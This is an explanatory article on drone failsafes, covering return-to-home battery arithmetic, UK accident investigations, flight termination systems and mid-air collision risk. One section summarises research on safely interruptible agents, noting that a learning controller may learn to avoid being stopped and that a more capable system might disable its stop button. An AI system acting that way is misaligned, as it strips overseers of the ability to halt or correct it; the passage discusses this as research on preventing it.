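Return time = distance ÷ (airspeed − headwind)

A drone 2 km away with an airspeed of 15 m/s gets home in 133 seconds in still air. Against a 10 m/s headwind, its ground speed falls to 5 m/s and the trip takes 400 seconds. Against a 15 m/s headwind, it makes no progress. With the 10 m/s wind behind it on the way out, the drone would have covered the same distance in 80 seconds, so a pilot who turns round with half the battery left may already be too late.

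Hovering before returning uses some of the battery the drone needs to get back. Suppose the drone has eight minutes of power left when it loses its link, and uses power at the same rate whether hovering, climbing, flying or descending. Climbing to its return height takes 10 seconds, and descending 60 m at 1.5 m/s takes 40 seconds.

| | Still air | 10 m/s headwind |
|---|---|---|
| Flight home | 133 s | 400 s |
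| Climb and descent | 50 s | 50 s |
| Total | 183 s | 450 s |
| Longest possible hover first | 297 s | 30 s |

The drone can wait nearly five minutes for the link to come back in still air, but even a one-minute hover is too long in the headwind. After that hover, it would reach home, start to descend and run out of power about 45 m above the ground. In practice, the low battery would probably trigger a landing before the drone reached home. PX4 suggests a longer delay for long-range flights so that brief dropouts do not end them, but these flights also need the most power to get back.

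A fixed battery threshold does not solve this. If a full charge lasts 20 minutes and the drone turns back at 25%, it has 300 seconds left, which is plenty in still air but far too little in the headwind. PX4 therefore has an optional failsafe that compares the remaining flight time with the time needed to return, including the climb, the descent and a safety margin. It triggers earlier when the drone is farther away, and it can end a hover that has gone on too long. But it never triggers if the autopilot has no estimate of the remaining flight time, and the pilot gets no warning that the estimate is missing. For batteries that PX4 measures itself, there is no estimate until someone enters the battery's capacity, which is blank by default.

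*Drone FEEDBACK Edition 16* (2026), from the confidential aviation reporting scheme CHIRP, describes a UK owner who had been filming fireworks at night and switched off the controller, forgetting that the drone was still in the air. About 15 minutes later the drone was in the road, half on the kerb, and had apparently clipped a parked car on the way down. CHIRP thinks the drone was probably set to hover if it lost its link, so it stayed there until its battery ran low and then landed on whatever was below.

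### Returns that went wrong in the UK

Strong wind has also prevented real drones from returning or holding their position. A Dorset Police drone could not get back because the wind was stronger than its pilot expected. DroneXL (2022) reports that it lost contact, began an automatic landing and hit the side of a house. The pilot's app had displayed a strong-wind warning but not the wind speed. In Brixton, London, in January 2018, an Aeryon Skyranger could not hold its position because the wind exceeded its limits. According to the AAIB, the position warning and the automatic return together triggered a software error, and the drone started to land away from its home point. It lost its link, probably because it had drifted behind a five-storey building, and hit a tree.

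A fault can also take away the data a drone needs to return. In December 2019, a DJI Matrice 600 Pro had a GPS-compass error just after take-off, at a height of about 20 m, and switched to a mode that needs manual flying. DroneDJ's *UK drone crash leads to safety recommendations for pilots* (2020) reports that the pilot and an observer tried to start a return as the drone drifted off with the wind, but it crashed in a residential area.

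In the best-documented case, a police search team was flying a 500 g Parrot Anafi over a quarry in Oxfordshire on an April night in 2021 when the pilot became aware of mist and found the drone's light harder to see. The pilot pressed the return button, but the drone did not come back. AAIB's *Parrot Anafi USA* (2021) reports that the drone had taken off 37 seconds after being switched on and had not acquired a satellite signal before or during the flight, so it had not recorded a home point to return to. It drifted away and landed itself in a playground about 5 km to the north, where it was found undamaged the next day.

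The pilot probably wanted the drone back because of mist, but the mist did not cause the return to fail. The drone could still respond to manual control for two minutes after the pilot first pressed the button, but the log contains no manual inputs from that time. The pilot seems to have relied on the automatic return until it was too late to fly the drone back by hand. The manufacturer said the control app would have warned that there was no satellite signal. The police operator has since updated its in-flight checklist to include checking that the home point is locked.

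The manufacturer's log also showed errors in the pilot's account. The pilot remembered pressing the button once and then again to cancel, but the log shows five presses. Although the pilot reported a light wind from the east, the drone ended up to the north. People often misremember a stressful few minutes, so these errors don't suggest dishonesty. However, most short accident summaries have no log to check the pilot's memory against.

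### Power lines and cancelled returns

On 26 November 2024, a DJI Mavic 3 Enterprise was on an automated mapping flight in Elmbridge, Surrey. The AAIB (2025) summary says it began to behave erratically and did not respond to the return command, so the pilot guided it over a field, where it came down. In CHIRP's *Highways England Report*, however, the advisory board thought the detailed flight logs suggested that the drone had hit something in the air after the pilot pressed the return button. The board also discussed how hard it is to tell from a distance whether a climbing drone will clear a cable between pylons.

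If the board is right, the drone responded to the command and hit a power line during the return climb. This is plausible but does not explain the erratic behaviour that the summary places before the command. Either the drone already had a fault, or the summary has the order of events wrong. In both cases, the board's advice to measure the height of nearby lines before the flight and plan to stay well clear of them is useful.

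Obstacle sensors may not prevent a collision. In May 2026, a DJI Mini 5 hit a high-voltage line in Sutton, London, while its pilot was relying on automatic obstacle avoidance. The AAIB notes that the system was not designed to detect power lines. Thin cables are hard for cameras to detect, especially in poor light, and many returns happen at night or in bad weather.

Cancelling an automatic return can go wrong too. On 1 December 2025, a DJI M30T was searching for a missing person at night near Willington, County Durham, when its battery ran low and it started to return automatically, according to a two-sentence summary by the AAIB (2026). Someone, presumably the remote pilot, cancelled the return and flew the drone manually, and it hit a power line that nobody had seen.

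The summary does not show that the pilot should have trusted the automation, because it omits the drone's position, its return height and the height of the line. The automatic return might have cleared the line, or hit it sooner. The summary also omits the reason for cancelling the automatic return, which may have been a good one, such as an obstacle on the way home or a last look at a possible sighting. It does show that a low battery, darkness and manual flying can be dangerous together.

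CHIRP reprinted the report of a longer investigation into a training flight in south Wales in March 2025. A Velos V3, a small unmanned helicopter, had several radio failsafe errors, flew to a pre-set safe point and began to land. The pilot acknowledged this and switched it back to its planned route. The drone then changed modes without a command and fell to the ground, where its battery caught fire. The likely cause was interference from a new 250-watt transponder, a device that broadcasts an aircraft's position to others. The operator had installed it to prepare for flights in airspace that requires one.

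In hindsight, the pilot should have let the drone land. But two earlier radio errors on the same flight had cleared harmlessly, and the drone had returned to a safe place and appeared to be working. A failsafe triggered by a brief fault often looks unnecessary by the time the pilot has to decide whether to cancel it.

These cases can show that a certain kind of failure happens, which is enough to justify a pre-flight check or a design change, but not how often it happens. The AAIB warns that its shortest summaries rely largely on what the person in charge of the aircraft reported, and that it cannot assure their accuracy. A drone that loses its link, flies home and lands normally is also unlikely to appear in an accident bulletin, so a list of failed returns is little help in judging whether pilots should cancel fewer automatic returns.

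### Choosing a landing site in flight

Return to home is the right response only if home is still the best place to go, and *Challenges and Opportunities in UAS Mission and Contingency Management* (Nagarajan, Dauer and Holzapfel, 2026) describes missions in which it may not be. A cargo drone flying between regional airports might encounter a storm, or rescue helicopters working at a motorway accident, and have to choose between turning back and diverting to another airport. A drone serving an offshore wind farm could return or, as a last resort, deliberately crash into the sea. For a drone bringing aid to a disaster area, there may be no known safe place to crash, and the aid agency may need the drone for the next delivery.

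Nagarajan and colleagues think fixed rules are probably enough for most cargo flights. They argue that larger drones on more complicated missions will need to replan on board, particularly where the radio link is unreliable or the remote pilot has limited information about what is happening. In those conditions, the pilot may be unable to send a better plan in time.

Tekaslan and Atkins (2026) show in *Airspace-aware Contingency Landing Planning* how software could make such a plan for a winged aircraft. They tested the software on a simulated Cessna 182, a four-seat light aircraft, gliding without engine power near Washington, D.C. An aircraft in this state cannot climb, so it cannot regain the height it loses in each turn.

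Their planner starts from the aircraft's position, height and direction of travel. It tries a range of possible next moves, works out where each would take the aircraft in the given wind, and continues from the most promising ones until a path reaches the start of an approach to a landing site. It scores a partial path as follows:

Total cost = exposure to air traffic so far + estimate of what lies ahead

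Exposure is the time the path spends in or near busy air routes and prohibited zones. The estimate favours paths that descend at a suitable angle, get closer to the site, line up with the approach and avoid densely populated areas. A separate step chooses the landing site, based partly on how much a landing there would disrupt other traffic.

To find the busy areas, Tekaslan and Atkins divided the airspace into 9,000 blocks (30 by 30 by 10) and counted how much of the recorded traffic to and from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport passed through each one. The recording covers the afternoon and evening of 29 January 2025, ending when an airliner and an army helicopter collided there. Only 9.3% of the blocks contained any of this traffic, so a gliding aircraft often has room to avoid it. Low-flying aircraft do not always appear in such data, so the planner also includes helicopter routes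 from aeronautical charts.

The planner took an average of 2.9 seconds on a laptop when it accounted only for air traffic. An aircraft gliding at 40 m/s covers about 120 m in that time, which matters little at an altitude of 1,000 m but could matter a great deal just after take-off. The planner's paths posed less combined risk to people in the air and on the ground than those from the comparison method, which builds routes from straight lines and fixed turns.

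The test simplifies the problem by assuming that the aircraft can reach at least one landing site and that the wind is steady and known to the planner. Several of the British drones crashed because the wind was stronger than expected. The traffic map is based on historical data, so a path through a normally quiet block could still meet an aircraft. Tekaslan and Atkins plan to add live traffic. Even so, a planner like this would be a big improvement for a large fixed-wing drone whose only programmed response is to fly home, because home may be out of gliding range.

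### Taking over late and handing back

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the US Air Force's F-16s works quite differently from a drone's return. It stops a pilot from flying a working aircraft into the ground. The system continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored terrain map. If a crash is imminent and the pilot does not respond to a prompt, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls into a climb at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. It then gives control back to the pilot.

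In *Point of Recovery*, Shapiro describes how Auto GCAS saved a student who had passed out in a turn of more than 8 g. The jet fell from over three miles up to under 4,400 feet (1,340 m) while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the jet out with less than four seconds left.

Its designers set three requirements, in order of priority:

1. **Do no harm.** The system must not lose control of the aircraft, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or put them in danger.
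2. **Do not interfere.** It must let the pilot fly low, attack ground targets and fly in close formation, and act only when it has to.
3. **Prevent collisions.** It must steer the aircraft away from the ground automatically.

The system's purpose is to prevent collisions, but this ranks last among its priorities. An industrial emergency stop, by contrast, overrides every other function because stopping a machine is usually harmless. Pulling a fighter up unexpectedly while another is flying just above it could cause a collision. Pilots might also switch off a system that kept interrupting them. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* says the system acts at the last instant and that the pilot can override it.

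Acting late reduces false activations, because by then the aircraft will almost certainly crash without intervention. Automatic emergency braking in cars also acts late for this reason, but at motorway speed a car may have to start braking before its sensors can confirm an obstacle. Auto GCAS has an easier problem because hills do not move, the system has a map of them, and climbing is nearly always the right way to avoid one.

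Testers triggered 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure. If those recoveries were a fair sample of real ones, the true failure rate is probably below about one in 550. The US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* page credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop it, counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Neither page has a date, so one may just be more recent. The U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) reports that the service was still expanding and upgrading the system.

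These counts are better evidence than a list of drone accidents, because it is fairly clear what would have happened without the system. An unconscious pilot in a steep dive a few seconds from the ground would almost certainly have died. But the counts do not include needless activations or crashes that the system failed to prevent. When Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed the programme in 2003, its accident figures were also incomplete because they left out hours flown. With the hours added, he found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because the pilot had reacted too slowly or was incapacitated. This finding helped persuade the Air Force to adopt the system.

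A drone's return is harder to design on these principles. Auto GCAS needs to fly the aircraft for only a few seconds before returning control to the pilot on board. A drone that has lost its link may have to fly for several minutes and then land, with nobody to take over. It also cannot wait until the last moment to act, because waiting uses power it needs to get home.

The ground-avoidance part does transfer to drones. In 2012, NASA tested a small version on a research drone called DROID, using a smartphone app connected to the autopilot. NASA's *DROID* (2012) describes the drone making a hard climbing turn to avoid a rocky ridge. Because the software ran on board, the drone no longer needed constant contact with the ground station. The project manager told The Air Cache (2012) that the drone had consistently pulled up close to the last possible moment, even when the link dropped out just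 before it would have hit the mountain. Power lines would be harder to avoid because terrain maps do not normally include cables, so the drone would have to detect them itself.

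## When should a flight be ended by force, and who can order it?

Flight termination deliberately ends a flight at once, usually destroying the aircraft. A drone's ordinary failsafes, such as returning home, are meant to land it intact. Termination is for cases where these have failed or are unreliable, and where a crash in a known place is better than letting the drone fly on to an unknown one.

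### Ways to bring a drone down

The simplest way to end a flight by force is to cut the motors. A falling multirotor keeps much of its forward speed. If its motors stop at 25 m/s and a height of 20 m, it lands about 50 m further on, according to the AAIB's *Alauda Airspeeder Mk II* (2021). A winged drone that glides 10 m for every metre of height it loses can cover a kilometre from a height of 100 m. To bring such a drone down nearby, designers use a *commanded descent*, in which the control surfaces move to positions that force it into a dive or a steep spiral.

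A parachute makes the landing gentler, but its location harder to predict. The parachute needs height to open, and then the drone drifts with the wind. A descent from 60 m at 5 m/s takes 12 seconds, during which a 10 m/s wind carries the drone 120 m.

The table shows the impact energy of a 5 kg drone, ignoring air resistance in the two falls:

| How the drone comes down | Impact speed | Impact energy |
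|---|---|---|
| Falls 3 m | 7.7 m/s | 147 J |
| Falls 60 m | 34 m/s | 2,943 J |
| Parachute, slow descent | 3 m/s | 23 J |
| Parachute, fast descent | 5 m/s | 63 J |

Air resistance might halve the energy of the 60 m fall, but that would still leave more than 20 times the energy of the fast parachute descent. Even the 3 m fall could kill someone wearing a hard hat, according to an oil and gas industry tool the AAIB used for assessing dropped objects.

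Regulators disagree about how much impact energy is acceptable. European rules for low-risk flights use a limit of 80 J, which *Final Report No. 2390*, from the Swiss accident investigator STSB, traces to military research from around the First World War. US rules from 2021 set limits of about 15 J or 34 J for flights over people, depending on how restricted the flight is. The 5 kg drone, descending under its parachute at 5 m/s, would be below the European limit but above both American ones. The comparison is rough because the American limits concern the energy a rigid object transfers to a person, and a drone that crumples transfers less. A 13.2 kg Swiss delivery drone descending at the same speed under a fully working parachute has 165 J, twice the European limit.

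### Over a field or over a town

Whether to terminate depends largely on what is below. Some invented numbers show how much. Say a falling drone hits anyone within an area of 5 m². Farmland has one person outdoors per square kilometre, and a busy town has 4,000. A fault leaves a 10% chance that the drone will fly on out of control and fall on the town, and a 90% chance that the pilot will recover it safely. The chance of hitting someone is then:

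| Where the drone is now | Terminate at once | Wait and try to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Over farmland, heading for the town | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 500 |
| Over the town | 1 in 50 | 1 in 500 |

The fault is the same in both rows, but terminating the flight is 400 times safer than waiting over farmland and ten times more dangerous over the town. The person with the button therefore has to weigh the effects of pressing it, which ISO 13850 does not require of a factory machine's operator. The table leaves out other aircraft. A drone over empty countryside may be heading for an airport, which strengthens the case for ending the flight early.

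### Salisbury Plain, December 2025

On 11 December 2025, a team was testing an experimental fixed-wing drone over Salisbury Plain, a military training area in southern England. Shortly after launch, the ground station lost command and control of the drone, which flew through its geofence. The team tried and failed to restore accurate navigation. After confirming that the drone was not over a populated area, the ground control operator terminated the flight. The drone dropped vertically and was destroyed, but nobody was hurt, according to AAIB's *Experimental Drone Variant 4J* (2026).

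The cause was a fault in the navigation module being tested, which handled visual navigation and was also supposed to switch to another source, such as GPS, when necessary. Visual navigation failed, and the same fault blocked the switch to a backup. The operator has since built fallback logic into the flight control system so that it can switch to other navigation sources. It has also added a clear alert for the remote pilot when there is a problem with the position data. Its review concluded that pilots need a clearer briefing on termination before each flight and thorough emergency training.

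Checking before terminating was sensible, but the drone was already outside its permitted area. At 25 m/s, a drone covers 750 m during a 30-second check, which is a long way if the test area borders a town. The AAIB's short account relies on the pilot's report and the operator's own investigation. It leaves out how the team located a drone whose navigation had failed, and why the termination command worked after the ground station had lost control. A separate termination link would explain why the command worked.

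### A stop path of its own

A termination system is most useful when the flight software has crashed or the main radio or battery has failed. It therefore needs its own receiver, its own power and its own way of stopping the motors. If it relies on the flight software to stop them, a software crash may disable it too.

A demonstration at Goodwood Aerodrome in southern England in July 2019 shows how easily designers can miss a shared part. The Alauda Airspeeder, a 95 kg drone and scaled-down version of a planned racing aircraft, was flying in front of about 200 guests when the pilot lost control about a minute after take-off. A colleague beside the pilot tried the kill switch, but it did not work. Without a radio link, the software kept the last throttle setting and levelled the drone, which climbed to about 8,000 feet (2,400 m), into airspace where airliners wait to land at Gatwick. When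 the battery ran out, the drone fell into a field 40 m from occupied houses, with an impact energy of about 24,800 J.

The kill switch had its own battery and radio frequency, but its circuit shared a relay with the flight controller. Its radio link was one-way, so nobody could tell whether it was still connected without trying to use it. The team had checked signal strength around the site for the main radio but not for the kill switch. In its safety assessment, the team counted the switch as protection against a lost link but did not consider what would happen if the switch failed too. The AAIB could not establish exactly why the pilot lost control.

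The designers had wired the relay so that the flight controller stayed powered if the kill switch lost power. This prevented a flat battery in the kill switch from bringing down a working drone, but it also meant that a kill switch without power could not stop a runaway one. The AAIB thought it would have been safer in this case to trigger the kill switch automatically. It also recommended that the UK Civil Aviation Authority require a detailed evaluation of onboard systems that operators rely on to control serious risks. The Authority responded by updating its risk assessment method.

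### A simple monitor over a complex controller

A person may be too slow to decide when to use an independent stop path. ASTM F3269, a standard from the US-based ASTM International, describes an automatic method called *run-time assurance*. Most of the time, the aircraft is flown by a complex controller that may be impossible to test in every situation, for instance because it uses machine learning. A much simpler monitor, which engineers can test thoroughly, checks whether the aircraft is about to leave its safe limits. If so, it switches control to an equally well-tested recovery function, which might turn the aircraft back or end the flight. The fighter jets' automatic ground collision avoidance works on the same principle, but with a human pilot in place of the complex controller.

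The monitor must act while recovery is still possible, so it needs room between the drone and the edge of its permitted area. A multirotor flying towards the edge at 15 m/s and a height of 60 m needs 52.5 m to stop if it takes a second to react and then brakes at 3 m/s². If braking fails and the monitor cuts the motors, the drone falls for 3.5 seconds and can travel another 52.5 m. The monitor therefore has to start braking 105 m from the edge. In a square test area 500 m across, that leaves a square 290 m across for flying at full speed, about a third of the area. Wind and position errors would shrink it further.

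Run-time assurance makes safety depend less on the complex controller and more on the monitor's data. If a monitor had used the position from the faulty module on Salisbury Plain, it might not have detected the drone crossing the geofence. A monitor can easily check a boundary, but detecting people below is much harder and might make the monitor too complex to test thoroughly.

### Controllers that learn from being stopped

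If the controller learns from experience, repeated interruptions may change how it behaves. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a robot that can sort boxes indoors or earn a larger reward by carrying boxes in from outside. When it rains, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside to keep it dry. The robot then earns less outdoors and may learn to stay inside, although the person didn't intend to teach it that. A more capable system might learn to disable the stop button.

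Orseau and Armstrong call a learner *safely interruptible* if interruptions do not prevent it from eventually learning the behaviour that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it. Whether a learner qualifies depends on how it updates its estimates. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, both move their estimate of an action's value towards a target:

Target = reward + discount × value of the next action

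Q-learning estimates an action's value using the best next action it knows, whereas Sarsa uses the action that actually comes next. If an operator forces a drone to land while it is learning a delivery route, Sarsa counts the low value of landing against the move just before it, so the drone may learn to avoid that part of the route. Q-learning does not, because forcing a landing does not change what the best action would have been. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible as long as the learner still gets enough uninterrupted experience to explore. Ordinary Sarsa is not, but a small change to the algorithm makes it safely interruptible.

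These proofs assume unlimited experience, so a drone could still pick up bad habits in a finite amount of training. They also don't guarantee that a stop command will arrive. A controller that stops learning before it enters service cannot adapt to interruptions there, but it may already have adapted to them in training. Designers would want a drone to learn from some interruptions but not others. Being stopped should teach it to stay inside the geofence, but not to avoid places with good radio reception, where operators are more likely to stop it.

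### Orders given by mistake

On US test ranges, a range safety officer, who has a dedicated command panel, has the authority to end a flight. On 29 March 1999, however, a Global Hawk, a $45 million US Air Force surveillance drone, was working normally when it received "arm" and "destruct" commands from a range that was not involved in the flight, according to NASA's *Lessons Learned* (1999). The drone rolled onto its back, shut down its engine and set its flaps for a spiral, according to Time's *The Pentagon Capers*. It crashed in the California desert about 20 minutes into the flight, causing no injuries or damage on the ground, Baker (1999) reported in *Global Hawk UAV crashes at Edwards*.

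The signal came from Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. Norris, an aviation journalist, quotes the manufacturer's programme manager as saying that someone there, more than 250 km away, was testing a termination signal. According to FlightGlobal, the Air Force required teams to coordinate frequencies only within their own training area, and Nellis was in a different one. The drone's altitude made the problem worse, because a receiver 12 km above flat ground can pick up a transmitter on the ground about 450 km away, compared with about 40 km for a receiver at 100 m.

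The termination system acted on a valid command but could not check who had sent it. The standard system at the time used a simple sequence of three tones. Tow (2011), in *Advanced Command Destruct System (ACDS) Enhanced Flight Termination System (EFTS)*, explains that the Global Hawk crash and another accidental termination in 2001 led NASA and the Air Force to develop an encrypted link. It entered service in 2010 and had not failed in about 80 ground tests and flights by March 2011. With so few uses, the true failure rate could still be as high as one in 27. Encryption stops a stray signal from ending a flight, but it could block a genuine order if the transmitter and receiver have different keys.

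The right person can also give the order by mistake. In June 2020, a police pilot in Crawley, England, was searching for a missing person at night when an unfamiliar icon appeared on the controller's screen. The pilot tapped it to clear it, but it was the emergency cut-out, and the drone fell about 70 feet (21 m) into a pond. The cut-out required three taps within three seconds to prevent accidental use, according to the AAIB's *Aeryon SkyRanger R60* (2021). But people also tend to tap repeatedly when a message won't go away. The pilot had about four hours' experience on this type of drone and had not flown in the previous 28 days.

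A British Army Watchkeeper drone crashed on 13 June 2018 after its pilot deliberately cut the engine. The drone had touched down too far along the runway at Aberporth in Wales, and its computer failed to register the landing. Near the end of the runway, the system automatically aborted the landing and climbed away to try again. The pilot cut the engine at a height of 12 m, and the drone glided over a road and hit a tree near a school, 900 m beyond the planned touchdown point. Forces News' *Military Drone Crashed Into A Tree In Wales, MOD Report Reveals* quotes the Ministry of Defence's finding that the drone "would have completed its automatic go-around", after which the crew could have commanded another approach.

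A drone that lands badly and then powers up near the end of the runway looks much like one that is out of control, and the crew had only seconds to tell the difference. But cutting the engine removed the drone's best chance of avoiding the road and the school, because a drone gliding at 12 m has little height left to reach a safe place.

### When software turns off the motors

On 16 December 2024, the motors of two Amazon MK30 delivery drones shut off in flight at a test site in Pendleton, Oregon, although nobody had ordered a termination. The drones fell from 217 and 183 feet (66 and 56 m), four minutes apart, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025). Their software, which is supposed to stop the propellers after landing, had wrongly registered that they were on the ground. The NTSB's record for one crash, reproduced in RecallCheck's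 *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, gives the probable cause as an improper altitude indication from a recent software update.

Accounts differ on the role of rain. According to NTSB documents cited by Claims Journal, the update had made the drones' lidar, a laser distance sensor, more prone to errors in rain. FLYING Magazine's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* cites the NTSB's final report that there was no rain in the area that day.

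Amazon had also removed the "squat switches", metal prongs that physically confirmed a landing on earlier models, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Amazon responds to media as NTSB releases findings from Oregon drone crashes*. Futurism reports that Amazon told Bloomberg it was irresponsible to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented an accident. A switch can fail too, but one that has to touch the ground is unlikely to fail for the same reason as a laser altitude reading, so requiring both to confirm a landing would probably have kept the motors running.

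In the Swiss parachute accident, the decision to end the flight was questionable and the termination system was faulty. On 9 May 2019, a Matternet M2 drone was flying back to a hospital in Zurich after delivering blood samples for Swiss Post. About a minute after take-off, it began to vibrate strongly and two of its motion sensors disagreed. The drone carried three sensors, but its software could compare only two sets of calculations at a time, so it could not identify which sensor was wrong. When the disagreement passed a limit, the software stopped the motors and released the parachute.

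A sharp edge at the attachment point cut the parachute line. The drone fell about 100 m into a wood, roughly 50 m from a group of young children. Nobody was hurt, but neither the children nor their teachers had heard the warning signal. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Swiss Post Suspends Drone Delivery Service After Second Crash*, Matternet said that the system had triggered "nominally", in line with its specification. The STSB considered the specification part of the problem. The person monitoring the flight could order the drone to land, hold, continue or return, but could not see the vibrations in the data and had no chance to intervene.

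Earlier, in January 2019, a short circuit cut off satellite positioning on a nearly identical drone, which stopped its rotors and came down by parachute in Lake Zurich. International Post Corporation's *Swiss Post to resume drone flights for medical services* (2019) said the drone's safety mechanisms had "worked flawlessly". The STSB later noted that the drone had still been stable and a landing under power would not have been impossible.

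The STSB recommended that the drone try to end its flight in a controlled way before releasing the parachute. This seems to conflict with the AAIB's view that the Goodwood drone should have terminated automatically, but that drone had no other failsafe, whereas the Zurich drones could hover, land or return. Matternet removed the sharp edges, added a second parachute line and fitted a louder siren. It also changed the software to use the two sensors better protected from vibration, with the third as a backup.

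### Two error rates

A termination system can fail to end a flight that needs ending, as at Goodwood, or end one that does not, as with the Global Hawk. Designers have to balance a *missed termination* against a *needless termination*, and adding backups does not automatically reduce both. Suppose that one channel, with its own sensor and logic, misses one needed termination in 100 and triggers needlessly on one flight in 10,000. If the channels fail independently, the error rates depend on how many have to agree:

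| What triggers termination | Missed, when needed | Needless |
|---|---|---|
| One channel alone | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 flights |
| Either of two channels | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 flights |
| Both of two channels | 1 in 50 | 1 in 100 million flights |
| Any two of three channels | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 33 million flights |

Letting either of two channels terminate the flight makes a missed termination much less likely but doubles the number of needless ones, which may be a good choice over an empty test range next to a town. Requiring both channels to agree has the opposite effect. Three channels with a majority vote reduce both errors and can also identify which channel is wrong, which the Zurich drone's software could not do.

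The figures in the table are optimistic because channels rarely fail independently. The two Amazon drones fell within minutes of each other while testing the same software upgrade. Three copies of that software in one drone could easily have outvoted a correct sensor. Different kinds of sensor and separately written software help more than extra copies.

As with traffic alerts, needless terminations may outnumber needed ones. If a fleet makes 100,000 flights a year and two of them need terminating, a single channel with these error rates causes ten needless terminations a year and misses a needed one about once in 50 years. The needless crashes could easily do more harm than the missed terminations if the fleet flies over a town, but might only cost money over a remote range.

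The balance changes again when people are on board. Rockets carry termination systems that destroy them if they stray off course, to protect people on the ground. NASA (2023) warns that companies are reusing systems from uncrewed rockets on crewed ones without enough protection against accidental activation, which could kill the crew.

Designers can also reduce how often flights have to be terminated. The STSB compares a four-motor drone, which crashes or has to terminate its flight if one motor fails, with a six-motor one, which can usually land after losing two. If each motor fails once in 1,600 hours on average, the STSB's simplified calculation gives one total failure every 400 hours for the four-motor drone and about every 85,000 hours for the six-motor one. The real advantage is probably smaller, because a bird strike or a faulty batch of motors can disable two at once.

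## What happens to nearby aircraft when a drone hovers, holds or turns back?

A drone that hovers, circles or flies home can endanger other aircraft whose pilots expected it to do something else, whereas forcibly ending its flight mainly endangers people on the ground.

### How aircraft keep apart

*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes three layers of protection against mid-air collisions. The first is planning, such as having eastbound aircraft cruise at odd altitudes and westbound ones at even altitudes. If two aircraft still get too close, a controller tells one of them to turn, climb or descend, or the pilots see and avoid each other. The last layer is an automatic system that works in roughly the final minute before a possible collision. Worldwide jet traffic has grown eightfold since 1970, but the rate of mid-air collisions has fallen by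 a factor of nearly 100, to about one per 650 million flight hours.

Right-of-way rules determine which pilot should move. Two aircraft meeting head-on both turn right. If their paths cross, the pilot who has the other aircraft on the right gives way. The other pilot normally keeps the same course and speed, so that the aircraft's path is predictable. Many countries require small drones to give way to all other aircraft, according to *ANSP Considerations for Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Operations*, guidance from CANSO, the trade body for air traffic control providers. A proposed US rule would make exceptions.

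These layers protect airliners from each other much better than they protect light aircraft and helicopters from drones. Small drones mostly fly low, outside the airspace that controllers manage. CANSO also notes that a remote pilot flying a drone beyond visual line of sight cannot keep it clear of other aircraft by eye, the way a pilot on board can.

### When the prediction fails

Planning, right-of-way rules and automatic systems all depend on predicting where other aircraft will be. Suppose a light aircraft is flying at 100 knots (51 m/s), and a drone flying at 15 m/s at the same height crosses its path ten seconds ahead of it. The drone loses its radio link just as it crosses. If it brakes at 3 m/s², it will stop in five seconds, after travelling another 37.5 m.

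| What the drone does | Where it is when the aircraft arrives |
|---|---|
| Continues on its route | 150 m to the side |
| Brakes and hovers | 37.5 m to the side |
| Brakes, then lands at 3 m/s | 37.5 m to the side and 15 m lower |
| Brakes, then flies back the way it came | Directly in the aircraft's path |

A pilot who saw the drone cross would reasonably have expected it to keep going. But if the drone had been 150 m short of the aircraft's path when its link failed, continuing would have put it directly in the way, while braking would have kept it 112 m clear. An operator who chooses a failsafe before take-off cannot know where the drone will be relative to other aircraft if its link fails.

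A fixed-wing drone that holds by circling also keeps crossing the paths of other aircraft. At 25 m/s and a 30° bank, it flies a circle about 220 m across every 28 seconds. If another aircraft's route passes through the middle of that circle, the drone crosses that route twice a lap, either ahead of the aircraft or behind it.

For larger drones in controlled airspace, CANSO suggests a lost-link sequence that gives controllers time to react. The drone keeps its assigned height and heading for an agreed period, holds for another, then flies to its destination or an alternative. The controller cannot command the drone but can move other aircraft out of its way if the controller knows the timing, height and route in advance. A small drone outside controlled airspace may have no controller to do this.

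### What a pilot can see

Without a controller, a pilot has to spot the drone in time. Guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allows 12.5 seconds from first seeing an object to the aircraft changing course. This includes five seconds to recognise that the object is on a collision course and four to decide which way to turn. At 100 knots, an aircraft covers 643 m in 12.5 seconds.

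Pilots often spot small drones much later than that. In *Cleared to Land*, Wallace, Vance and colleagues (2019) had ten pilots fly a Cessna 172 on landing approaches over a small DJI quadcopter, which either hovered or moved from side to side. They also review an earlier experiment, *Seeing the Threat* (Loffi, Wallace and colleagues, 2016), in which 20 pilots looked for a fixed-wing drone and a quadcopter. The average distances below count only the passes on which a pilot saw the drone.

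| Drone | Share of passes on which pilots saw it | Average distance when seen | Time away at 100 knots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-wing (2016) | 84.2% | 790 m | 15 s |
| Quadcopter (2016) | 36.8% | Under 80 m | Under 2 s |
| Quadcopter moving sideways (2019) | 50% | 486 m | 9.4 s |
| Quadcopter hovering (2019) | 13.6% | 228 m | 4.4 s |

Wallace and colleagues calculate that a pilot approaching a stationary drone at only 65 knots would have 14.5 seconds to respond, two seconds more than FAA guidance allows for. However, they use the average distance at which pilots spotted moving drones. With the 228 m for hovering drones, the pilot would have 6.8 seconds, about half the time in the guidance.

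The 2019 experiment was small, and haze affected the first three of its four days. On those days, pilots saw the moving drone on 3 of 12 passes and the hovering drone on none of 16. On the clear day, they saw the moving drone on all 6 passes and the hovering drone on 3 of 6. Haze therefore explains many of the missed drones, but the hovering drone was harder to see in both conditions. Unlike pilots on an ordinary flight, these pilots also knew that a drone might be there.

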